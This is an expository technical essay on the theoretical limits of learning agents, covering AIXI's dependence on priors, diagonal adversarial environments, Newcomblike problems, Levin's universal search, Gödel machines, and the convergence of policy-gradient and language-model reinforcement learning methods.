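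A small change to an agent's prior can affect its behaviour forever. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a universal computer that gives AIXI a dogmatic prior, under which it obeys a given policy because it expects deviation to lead to hell, where it receives the minimum reward forever. If AIXI is to obey whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum value, programs written for the original computer need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

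The difference arises because a predictor sees the correct bit every day, whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the result of the action it took. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never takes. Suppose it earns 1 for each correct guess at the next bit, and a dogmatic prior makes it guess correctly every third day and wrongly on the others. It then earns an average of 1/3 a day, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing randomly. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI play the same slot machine forever, as long as the machine pays something.

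Leike and Hutter describe another bad prior for an agent with a limited lifetime. Suppose AIXI maximises reward over only the first 100 days and chooses between two buttons each day. The universal computer attaches a 100-bit key to every program and swaps the buttons on each day for which the key has a 1. All keys are equally likely, and one day's bit reveals nothing about the next, so both buttons always have the same expected value. Every policy is therefore optimal for this prior, and AIXI could follow any of them.

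These results also affect attempts to measure intelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy, including "do nothing", we can choose the prior's universal computer so that the policy scores as close to the maximum as we like.

They regard their own constructions as unnatural and hope that someone will find a natural universal computer. One attempt to define such a computer used the length of the programs that translate between computers, but the equations had no solution. Requiring a short translation to and from some reference computer doesn't help either, because we would then need to justify the choice of reference. Extra exploration makes an agent less dependent on its prior, but also leads it to take actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward.

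### Is the adversary contrived?

An engineer might reply that factories and markets don't run copies of the agent's source code, so a learner could fail in its adversarial environment and still succeed in every environment it will ever meet. We might therefore ask only for a learner that succeeds in all reasonably simple environments.

Legg (2006) examines this idea for prediction in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Complexity is again the length of the shortest program. A predictor's adversarial sequence has almost the same complexity as the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each prediction. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence.

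Legg also proves that for any n, some computable predictor eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many of them have printed a bit at that position, so it never gets stuck waiting for a program that has stopped. After enough data, it always finds a program that prints the true sequence.

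The stored number takes about n bits to write down, and no method can calculate it for every n. Legg proves that any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, since a simpler one would fail to learn some sequence of complexity below n. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence with a million random bits followed by 0s.

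There is also a limit to what we can prove about such predictors. For any consistent system of axioms that can express the claim, if n is large enough, no proof in the system shows that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through proofs until it found one and print the predictor, which would give the predictor a short description and contradict the result that it must be complex. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. He extends both results to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict its rewards.

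These results weaken the engineer's objection, but the objection is stronger if we take computing time into account. An environment must calculate the agent's answers to flip them, so it has to do at least as much computing as the agent. Legg shows that one short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. This learner runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts with the first one that fits the data. The sequence that flips the learner's own predictions takes longer than the 2ⁿ-step limit to compute, so the learner doesn't have to learn it.

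A learner can therefore escape the diagonal argument if it can always do far more computing than its environment. But Legg's program may need around 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the hundredth bit, and most real agents have much less computing power than the world around them. So the diagonal argument shows that an agent's success depends on what the rest of the world can compute, not that anything will defeat a given agent in practice.

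### Environments that respond to the agent

A competitor that can forecast the agent's behaviour well can exploit the agent without having its source code. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who has worked out a predictable player's rule can win every round.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which an autonomous car drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others, without other drivers knowing which. The experiment might well favour careful driving. But once such cars are common and known to be careful, people cut them off more often, which makes careful driving slower and reduces its safety benefits. Similarly, someone may avoid a cat video because they know the recommendation system will then show them many more.

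In these cases, what happens next depends on both the history and the agent's policy, including actions the agent might have taken but didn't. The definition of an environment that we have used so far excludes them, because it lets what happens next depend only on the history. The adversarial environment stores one particular program, so a different agent can get a reward of 1 every day in it. If it instead used the probabilities of whichever agent was present and rewarded the less likely action, no agent could average more than 1/2, and tossing a fair coin would be optimal.

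The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An open box always contains 5, and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or take both. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put 10 in the closed box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking only that box. Taking only the closed box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so taking both earns 5 more under any given policy. But the policy itself earns 5 + 5p on average, so the best policy is to always take only the closed box, which earns 10.

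Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and keeps exploring, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so if the learner settles on a policy, it earns an average of 5 when it could have earned 10.

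In other cases the learner never settles on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, goes to the city that the traveller is more likely to choose. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death randomises between the cities in the same proportions as the traveller. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. A common kind of learner, which almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, can't settle on this policy because it always strongly favours one city. Some learners whose choice probabilities change more gradually with their estimates find the right mixture in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy. But Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which learners of this kind never settle.

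A better algorithm can solve some of these problems. In Newcomb's problem, an algorithm that tried whole policies and compared their average rewards would find that the average, 5 + 5p, is highest when p is 1. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small problems like these. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues also let the environment simulate the agent. They propose measuring an agent's capacity for self-reflection by its performance across many environments that respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations.

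The diagonal argument becomes harder to avoid when several learners try to predict each other. A Bayesian learner's predictions are sure to converge if the true environment is among its hypotheses, but here the environment contains other learners, whose behaviour depends on their predictions of the first one. If the learner is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, none of them can be an environment that contains a copy of the learner.

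*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers at random in this case, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither answer is false.

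With such an oracle, Meulemans and colleagues can define agents whose hypotheses include worlds containing themselves and similar agents. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. When two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can expect the other to make the same choice, so they can cooperate. Agents that treat the other's choice as independent of their own would defect.

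No program can replace the oracle. If one could, these agents would be computable predictors that converge on every computable sequence, and Putnam's argument rules that out.

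## Can an algorithm search for the right algorithm?

If no single learning algorithm succeeds in every environment, we could try using a different one in each. A program could use the history so far to identify what kind of environment it is in, then run a suitable algorithm from a library. It could switch algorithms as it gathered more evidence, or write new ones.

However, a selector and the algorithms it selects from form one larger program that maps histories to actions. If all its parts are computable, this program is a computable policy, so the impossibility proof for computable learners applies to it too.

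Suppose the library contains only "always press left" and "always press right", and the selector starts with left. The selector earns nothing in its adversarial environment, but "always press right" would have earned 1 a day from the start, so the library contains an optimal algorithm. It doesn't help for the selector to switch to that algorithm on day 2, because the environment's copy of the selector switches too.

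Adding a second program to choose between selectors changes nothing, because the combination is still one program. The same is true of a machine that searches for new learning rules and then uses them.

An engineer who picks an algorithm for a familiar problem can do better than this, but only by knowing something about the problem. Picking "take action a" for world A tells the agent which world it is in, and the algorithm adds nothing more. A choice among 1,024 algorithms can convey up to ten bits of information about the environment. Someone could also present special-purpose algorithms to AIXI in its first observation, but according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, "it would be cheating" to then claim that AIXI had none built in. An engineer who had to identify the environment from its behaviour alone would be in the same position as the selector.

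### Levin's universal search

The selector has no reliable way to tell which algorithm is right. For some problems, though, we can recognise a correct answer. A single program can then search through all algorithms and take only a constant factor longer than the best of them.

Leonid Levin devised this method in the Soviet Union around 1970. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov thought it too abstract. Levin published it only after he got into trouble with the authorities and friends urged him to print everything he had while he still could.

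Suppose we have two programs for finding a factor of a large number and don't know which is faster on this number. If we alternate between them, we find a factor in at most twice the time the faster one needs. Universal search does this with all programs at once, giving a program of l bits a share of 2⁻ˡ of the running time. The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the shares add up to at most 1. The search proceeds in phases:

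1. In phase k, run every program of up to k bits, allowing 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps for a program of l bits.
2. When a program produces an answer, check it, and count the check towards the program's steps.
3. Stop if the answer is correct. Otherwise start phase k + 1.

Phase k takes at most 2ᵏ steps. A program of l bits that needs t steps, including the check, succeeds in the first phase that allows it at least t steps. The phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps in total, so the search time is roughly 2ˡ × t. Programs that never halt don't stall the search, because each phase cuts them off.

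The factor 2ˡ is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is only about as long as twelve characters of text. If the program needs 1,000 steps and the computer runs a billion steps a second, the search takes about a second for 20 bits and 40 million billion years for 100 bits.

Universal search is "optimal" in the sense that no program is faster by more than a constant factor, however large the number we want to factorise. This constant hides the time spent finding the program by blind search. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that the same limit applies to cleverer searches. A better way of scheduling programs is itself a program on the list, so a simple search that gives it a fixed share of the time is slower by at most a constant factor.

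*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) puts the typical constant far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to a program of more than 3,300 bits, or about 400 characters. Levin isn't convinced that it has to be so large. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so he suspects that people have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He admits this is "just a feeling", and the evidence is weak, because mathematicians start from centuries of earlier results that shorten what remains to be found. It is an open question whether some search algorithm comes within a factor of ten of every rival on all but finitely many problems.

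### Why it is hard to check a policy

Universal search has to check each answer because very short programs can print wrong answers almost at once. To check a proposed factor of a number, we only have to divide the number by it. Checking that a policy is optimal is much harder.

We can test a policy by running it and adding up its rewards. But Schmidhuber notes that if a task lasts the agent's whole life, testing one policy leaves no time to test another. Even if we knew a policy's exact value, we couldn't tell from that alone whether it was optimal. For example, if we know only that one policy for the workshop machine is worth 19.2, we can't tell that another is worth 20.

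We could confirm the optimal policy for that machine only because we had a table of its states. An agent in an unknown environment has no such table. Even in a known environment, ties between actions can make exact optimality undecidable.

Universal search can still help with a more modest goal, such as finding a plan that earns at least 15 in a fast simulator with fixed rules, because each candidate plan can be tested quickly. If no plan earns that much, the search never stops.

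### Replacing checks with proofs

Hutter's algorithm doesn't need to check each answer. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that always gives the right answer, and looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers. It runs three processes at once:

- One process gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length and lists every program that it can prove correct, together with a proven limit on its running time.
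- Another gets 10% and calculates these limits for the current input.
- The last gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest limit found so far.

For any such program p, Hutter's algorithm takes at most 5 times p's proven time limit, plus a multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the input. For example, the school method of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, while a method by Volker Strassen takes time proportional to n²·⁸¹. If a still faster method with a proof exists, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about 5 times as long on large enough tables, even if nobody has discovered that method yet.

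"Optimal" here means that, on large inputs, the algorithm's running time is within a factor of 5 of that of any program with a proof of correctness and a quickly calculated limit on its running time. The added constant includes the time spent searching for the proof. That time doubles with every extra bit of proof length, and for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm has to do this search only once if it remembers its progress, whereas Levin's factor multiplies the time for every new problem.

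In principle, this could speed up planning in known environments. We could give Hutter's algorithm the exhaustive 459-day search as a specification, and it would eventually find any provable shortcut, such as treating histories alike when they end in the same state of an MDP. But for an unknown environment there is no specification of the right answer, and Hutter says his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

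The proof system also can't prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct. The algorithm relies on every proof in the system being correct, so a proof that the algorithm is correct would also establish that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

### Problems with no fastest program

Hutter has to restrict the comparison to provably correct programs because Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another takes at most, say, the logarithm of its time on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes a trillion steps, the second takes about 40, and a third improves on the second in the same way.

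For these functions, no program is optimal even up to a constant factor. If "the right algorithm" means the fastest one, it doesn't exist, although every program in the series gives the right answers. The faster programs also get longer, and because each speedup holds only on "all but finitely many inputs", they may be slower on every input that anyone will ever try. No program can generate the whole series.

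Unlimited speed-ups of this kind are impossible for Levin's search problems if we count the time for checking answers. Universal search gives every program a fixed share of the running time, so no program can be faster than universal search by more than a constant factor. Hutter's algorithm doesn't check answers, and it avoids the speed-up theorem by ignoring programs without proofs.

### AIXItl

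Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, where t is the number of steps a program may take each day and l is the maximum length of a program in bits. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. A program could output an estimate that is too high, so AIXItl uses a program only after proving that it never overestimates its expected reward under AIXI's prior.

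Before it starts acting, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that qualify. Each day it runs all of them on the history and takes the action with the highest estimate. This takes about 2ˡ × t steps a day, or 10³³ if l is 100 and t is 1,000. The proof search usually takes much longer, because a proof about a program tends to be longer than the program.

AIXItl is "optimal" in that its estimate of reward is always at least as high as that of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. It can still earn less reward than one of those programs. If one program would earn 0.9 but its highest justifiable estimate is 0.3, and another estimates 0.4 and earns 0.4, AIXItl follows the second. AIXItl may also switch programs over time, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* concedes that a program may be unable to continue a strategy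 that another has begun, just as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game.

AIXItl is a computable policy, so there is an adversarial environment in which it gets no reward. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns expected reward under AIXI's prior rather than reward in the agent's actual environment.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change its own search method. It starts with any policy and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, the goal and whatever its designers assume about the environment. When it proves that a rewrite of its code would lead to higher expected reward than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite. The rewrite can also replace the proof searcher.

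According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, each rewrite is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one later. The proof behind each rewrite compares it with continuing the search, and the value of continuing includes everything the search might still find. A rewrite can therefore be "optimal" even if a far better one exists, as long as searching for the better one has no higher expected value. If the machine never finds a proof, it keeps its original policy and the theorem is trivially true.

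Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can reduce the enormous constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods, because its goal can take account of the time it spends. Suppose the machine starts by running AIXItl in an environment where it only has to press a lever for reward. A short proof may show that it should abandon AIXItl's long preparations and start pressing. But the original searcher still has to find the first useful proof using a form of universal search. The search time again grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that writes such a proof quickly.

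Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments the machine can never prove that any rewrite is useful. No rewrite helps the machine in its adversarial environment either, because that environment contains a copy of the machine that rewrites itself in the same way.

### A policy search that works

In *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, 2011), a computable algorithm really does learn to act optimally in a broad class of unknown environments. The algorithm, ODPS, tries out policies in episodes that end and start again, like games of chess. It works in rounds:

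1. Take the first N programs from a list of all programs, and let each choose actions for E episodes, with a limit on its computing time per action.
2. Find the program with the highest average score.
3. Use that program for the next X episodes, then start a new round with larger values of N, E, X and the time limit.

E grows faster than N, so the averages become reliable even though the algorithm compares more and more programs. For example, if scores have a variance of at most 1 and we test each of 100 programs for a million episodes, the chance that any average is off by 0.1 or more is at most 1%. X grows faster than N × E, so the share of episodes used for testing shrinks to zero. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the average score converges in probability to the highest value that computable policies can attain or approach.

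The impossibility proof doesn't apply to ODPS because ODPS assumes that the environment starts afresh each episode, so a given policy has the same expected score in every round. The environment must also be a POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations, and its episodes must not be too long on average or vary too much in length. The adversarial environment in the proof needs the whole history since the first day to compute what the learner will do next. An environment that starts afresh can't do this because it has no record of earlier episodes, not even of how many there have been.

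The restarts also remove traps, because a mistake can spoil only one episode. Assuming restarts is more realistic for games and simulators than for a robot that can fall off a cliff.

The convergence theorem gives no limit on how long learning takes. If the list starts with the shortest programs, a particular 100-bit program may come after some 10³⁰ others, and ODPS has to test each of them over many episodes. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber don't claim that the algorithm is practical. They suggest moving promising programs to the front of the list, which means the designer supplies an inductive bias.

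Their experiment used a much smaller list. The agent had to escape a 49-state maze. It saw only a 0 or a 1 at each step, and its moves often went wrong. Each policy was a table that chose between two actions based on the last few observations. The optimal policy needed three observations and was number 128 on the list, so the algorithm first tested it in round 13. It identified this policy reliably only from about round 20, when it was testing 200 policies a round. In the earliest rounds, it averaged over so few episodes that it often picked policies that had done well by luck.

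### Learning without a model of the environment

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a result without assuming restarts. Its agent, AIQI, predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, whereas AIXI and most earlier universal agents weigh models of the environment. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

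At a discount factor of 0.9, AIQI can predict the reward over the next 44 days and ignore the small remainder. It can check a prediction only after those days are over, so it rotates through at least 44 separate predictors. This way, the result of each predictor's last prediction is available by its next turn.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any positive ε, AIQI can be set up so that the gap between its value and the best value still attainable eventually stays below ε. This is a slightly weaker form of the strong asymptotic optimality that Inq achieves. AIQI has to randomise to meet this guarantee, because Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can meet it when ε is below 1/4.

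The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct probabilities of its future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to guarantee the grain of truth, as Meulemans and colleagues did, so AIQI isn't a computable policy and the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it. Kim and Lee's experiments use a computable approximation, for which an adversarial environment does exist.

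The guarantee doesn't protect AIQI from traps either. If one of its two actions is to press the red button from the prize and bomb worlds, and it acts at random on 1% of days, it presses the button by chance about once every 200 days, even if it expects a disaster.

### Shortening the search by learning

The enormous constants come from searching without any knowledge of which programs are likely to work. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue that learning reduces these constants. They build on Solomonoff's suggestion that experience with earlier problems lets a solver describe useful programs more briefly, for example by reusing parts of earlier solutions.

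Suppose a new task needs a 100-bit program, and the solver has already learned 60 of those bits from earlier tasks. Only 40 bits remain, so the factor falls from 10³⁰ to about 10¹², a speed-up of 2⁶⁰. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information shared by the training data and the solution. They also extend universal search from ordinary programs to language models that reason in steps, and argue that these models can serve as universal solvers too.

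The speed-up is limited by how much there is to learn. If a 50-bit program describes the process that generates both the data and the tasks, learning can make the solver at most 2⁵⁰ times faster, however much data it is trained on. Data drawn from Solomonoff's universal prior would give no speed-up, because universal search already divides its time in line with that prior. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning can help most when the source of the data is complex, contrary to the common view that a simple world is easier to learn. But a complex source only raises the limit, and the data still have to be relevant to the task.

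Learning also can't speed up the search for every program. The programs' shares of running time add up to at most 1, so once they reach that total, giving some programs a larger share leaves less for others. A solver trained on algebra may be slower than an untrained one on a task that needs a very different kind of program. This is the same trade-off as in the no-free-lunch theorems, though here a bad bias only delays the solution.

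Achille and Soatto also warn that larger models with more computing power might solve problems by brute force without learning anything that transfers to new ones. They compare such a system to a savant and propose measuring success per unit of time or computation. A test that ignores time can't distinguish a solver that has learned from one that tries every possibility.

They assume that the solver has a checker or knows the reward function, so the impossibility proof doesn't contradict their result. This assumption holds for proving theorems with a proof checker and writing code to pass a given set of tests. It excludes tasks where the agent must also learn what earns reward, as it must in an unknown environment.

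## How much does the choice of algorithm matter in practice?

In a finite MDP with discounted rewards, policy iteration finds an optimal policy from a table of the transition probabilities and rewards for every state and action. Practical algorithms often fail to find one because the table is unknown or too large to write out. Most of them start with a policy and improve it in small steps, using the rewards from trial runs. The choice of algorithm can greatly affect how close the resulting policy is to optimal and how long it takes to find.

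### The policy gradient

A policy gradient method adjusts the numbers that determine a policy's action probabilities, which we call its parameters. After each run, it makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely. For a run with actions a₁ to a_H in states s₁ to s_H and total reward r, it calculates

ĝ = r × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_H | s_H)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The method adds ηĝ to the parameters, where η is a small step size. The estimate ĝ varies by chance from run to run, but its average over all possible runs is exactly the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

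A softmax policy has one parameter, or score, for each action in each state. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose the operator of the workshop machine starts with every score at zero, and so chooses by tossing a fair coin each morning. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth 16 when the machine is good and 14 when it is worn. Running gently for one day and then returning to the coin is worth 2 + 0.9 × 16 = 16.4, while running hard is worth 3 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.6. The policy gradient therefore makes gentle running more likely. It also makes repairs more likely, since repairing a worn machine is worth 14.4 and running it is worth 13.6. Further steps keep making both actions more likely, which moves the policy towards the optimal one.

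The change in an action's score is proportional to the probability of taking that action. If the policy takes the best action only one time in a million, that action's score rises very slowly.

### The combination lock

Suppose a lock opens after 30 presses of left or right in the correct order, and the only reward is one point for opening it. An agent that tosses a coin for each press succeeds with probability 1/2³⁰, so it needs about 1.07 billion attempts on average. Until the first success, every reward is 0, so the gradient estimate ĝ is 0 and a policy gradient method learns nothing. Even the exact gradient would help little, because it starts at only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each press.

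If the lock gives no other feedback, no algorithm can do much better. As with the earlier 20-press lock, never repeating a code only halves the average, here to about 537 million attempts.

Suppose a display shows how many correct presses the agent has made, and a wrong press returns it to zero. The lock is then an MDP with 31 states. An algorithm that remembers which press reset the display in each state needs at most 31 attempts. A policy gradient method that starts by choosing each press with a coin toss still needs about 1.07 billion attempts before its first update, because it learns only from the reward, which the display doesn't change. The algorithm that remembers is over 30 million times faster on this lock, but it has no advantage on the lock without a display.

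An engineer could also help the policy gradient method by giving a small reward for each correct press. This changes the problem rather than the algorithm, and the engineer must know which presses are correct or have a display that shows them.

### Convergence in theory

The lock is hard for policy gradients partly because the agent has to find the reward by chance. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) study the case where the algorithm can calculate the gradient exactly. They cite a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that softmax policy gradients then converge to the optimum in any finite MDP with discounting, if the step size is small enough and runs can start in any state. Mei and colleagues later showed that the error after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/t. However, this rate includes a factor that depends on the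 lowest probability the policy gives an optimal action during training, which can be tiny.

Li and colleagues construct MDPs in which this makes convergence extremely slow. With step size η, discount factor γ and |S| states, the method needs at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring its average gap from the optimal value down to 0.07, where rewards lie between −1 and 1, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The result holds for γ above 0.96 and a large enough number of states. No state has more than three actions, and the policy starts by choosing evenly among them.

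The slowness comes from a chain of states whose values depend on each other. The time a state needs to converge is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. While the earlier states still have the wrong values, the best action in a later state can look bad, so the policy takes it less and less often. By the time the action starts to look good, its probability is so low that updates barely change its score.

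A variant called the natural policy gradient rescales the updates and avoids this problem. With exact gradients, it needs at most about 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the optimal value, however many states there are. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, values can be as high as 100, and coming within 1 of the optimal value takes at most around 10,000 updates. Li and colleagues think this helps explain the success of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that builds on the natural policy gradient. But their theorem is about the worst case, and anyone who can calculate exact gradients could use policy iteration instead.

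### Enough information but too little time

Sometimes a learner can gather enough information to act well but can't work out what to do in a reasonable time. Kane, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen in environments with a simple linear structure. Each state has d known numbers, called features, and its optimal value is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner doesn't know. The problem is statistically easy because the number of interactions the learner needs grows only polynomially with d and the length of the task.

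*Computational Complexity*, a book chapter that sketches the proof, shows why it is still computationally hard. The proof uses a logic puzzle like the one with n switches and N conditions. Each state is a setting of the switches, and the environment picks a condition that the setting fails to meet. The agent flips one of the three switches in that condition, receives a reward of −1, and continues until it reaches a particular solution. Since the solution meets the condition and the current setting doesn't, at least one of the three switches must differ from the solution, and flipping it brings the agent one step closer. The optimal value is therefore minus the number of switches that differ from the solution. This is a linear function of the switch positions, and its weights reveal the solution.

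In the full proof, the task has a time limit and gives its reward only at the end. The reward is negligible unless the agent has found the solution, so a fast algorithm learns almost nothing from the environment that it couldn't have calculated from the puzzle. If it could still find a good policy, it would solve the puzzle quickly. Kane and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably come within 1/4 of the optimal value, unless NP-hard puzzles like this one have fast randomised algorithms. Switching to another update rule can avoid Li and colleagues' lower bound, but not this one.

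### Learning from a goal

*Efficiency Separation Between RL Methods* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2023) proves a lower bound for a wide class of algorithms and presents a method that is not subject to it. The task resembles the lock without a display, but it includes a hint. The agent starts on one of two paths, chosen at random. On the first, its presses do nothing, and it ends at random in a final state that gives a reward or one that doesn't. On the second, its presses determine the final state, and only one sequence leads to the same rewarded state as on the first path. The agent can therefore easily learn from the first path which final state to aim for on the second.

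The lower bound covers methods that observe new states only through learned functions, such as estimates of future reward, and that are not built to treat one coordinate of a state differently from another. Pinon and colleagues show that Q-learning (which estimates the future reward of each action), policy gradients and some forms of planning by tree search are among them. For a task with H steps, any such method that makes far fewer than 2ᴴ calls to the environment fails with probability at least 1/3 on some version of the task.

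Goal-conditioned learning avoids this problem, because the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with H. It first presses at random and learns to predict each press from the current state and the run's final state. It then picks a state that gave a reward as its goal and makes the presses it predicts for a run ending there.

Pinon and colleagues also tested neural-network versions of these methods. The goal-conditioned method got 1,000 practice runs, while PPO and a form of Q-learning got 50,000 each. PPO and Q-learning soon failed as the sequences grew, while the goal-conditioned method still succeeded on much longer ones. This advantage depends on seeing the goal in advance, so it wouldn't help with the original lock.

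### Small decision trees

An algorithm may also fail because the designer has restricted what the policy can see. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train decision-tree policies, which people can read and check. The main environment is a grid of four cells with the goal in the bottom right. An optimal tree only needs to ask whether the agent is in the left column. If it is, the agent moves right, and otherwise it moves down.

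To build such a tree, the agent can ask about its position before it moves. It sees only the answers, not the position itself, and forgets them after each move. This makes the problem a POMDP in which the policy has no memory. Planning for POMDPs with unlimited memory and no time limit is undecidable in general. Finding the best memoryless policy that doesn't randomise is NP-hard but decidable, because there are finitely many to compare. If the agent can ask only about its row and its column, there are about ten million such policies here, few enough for a computer to test them all.

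Kohler and colleagues tested six algorithms, including Q-learning and policy gradients, with 100 different rewards for asking a question. The one-question tree is optimal for all 100 rewards. They trained each algorithm 100 times with each reward, and the most common result was a tree with no questions, which always moves in the same direction.

They then fixed the reward for asking at 0.5 and tried many combinations of settings, with a million training steps per run. Q-learning found the optimal tree in 3% of runs. When it was given the agent's position, it found an optimal policy in 50% of runs. The 50% rate includes runs with poor settings and shows how much the settings matter even on a four-cell grid.

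As a further check, Kohler and colleagues used tasks where the agent classifies points and its actions don't affect which point comes next. The answers to the agent's questions then contain all the information it can use to predict what follows, so the task is an ordinary MDP. The algorithms consistently found the optimal trees on these tasks, which supports the researchers' view that hidden information was the main cause of the failures. They recommend training a neural network first and then building a tree that imitates it, or fixing the shape of the tree in advance.

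### Training language models

The largest recent comparisons of algorithms use language models. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, and may then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and limits how far each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic, so it samples several answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard version then divides these differences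 by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 answers are wrong, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem, as with the lock.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time on comparing training choices. Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They measured the share of correct answers, R, on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted it with a curve:

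R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

Here C is the amount of computing, R₀ is the starting performance, and A is the ceiling that performance approaches with unlimited computing. C_mid is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply performance rises. For example, if R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 2, performance reaches 0.4 after 2,000 GPU-hours and about 0.58 after 8,000. A better algorithm could raise the ceiling or only approach the same ceiling with less computing.

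Some choices appeared to raise the ceiling. GSPO and CISPO, which limit updates differently from GRPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO, another GRPO variant. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because it reduced a mismatch between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it. By contrast, three ways of rescaling the rewards gave similar results, and keeping the processors busier mostly saved time.

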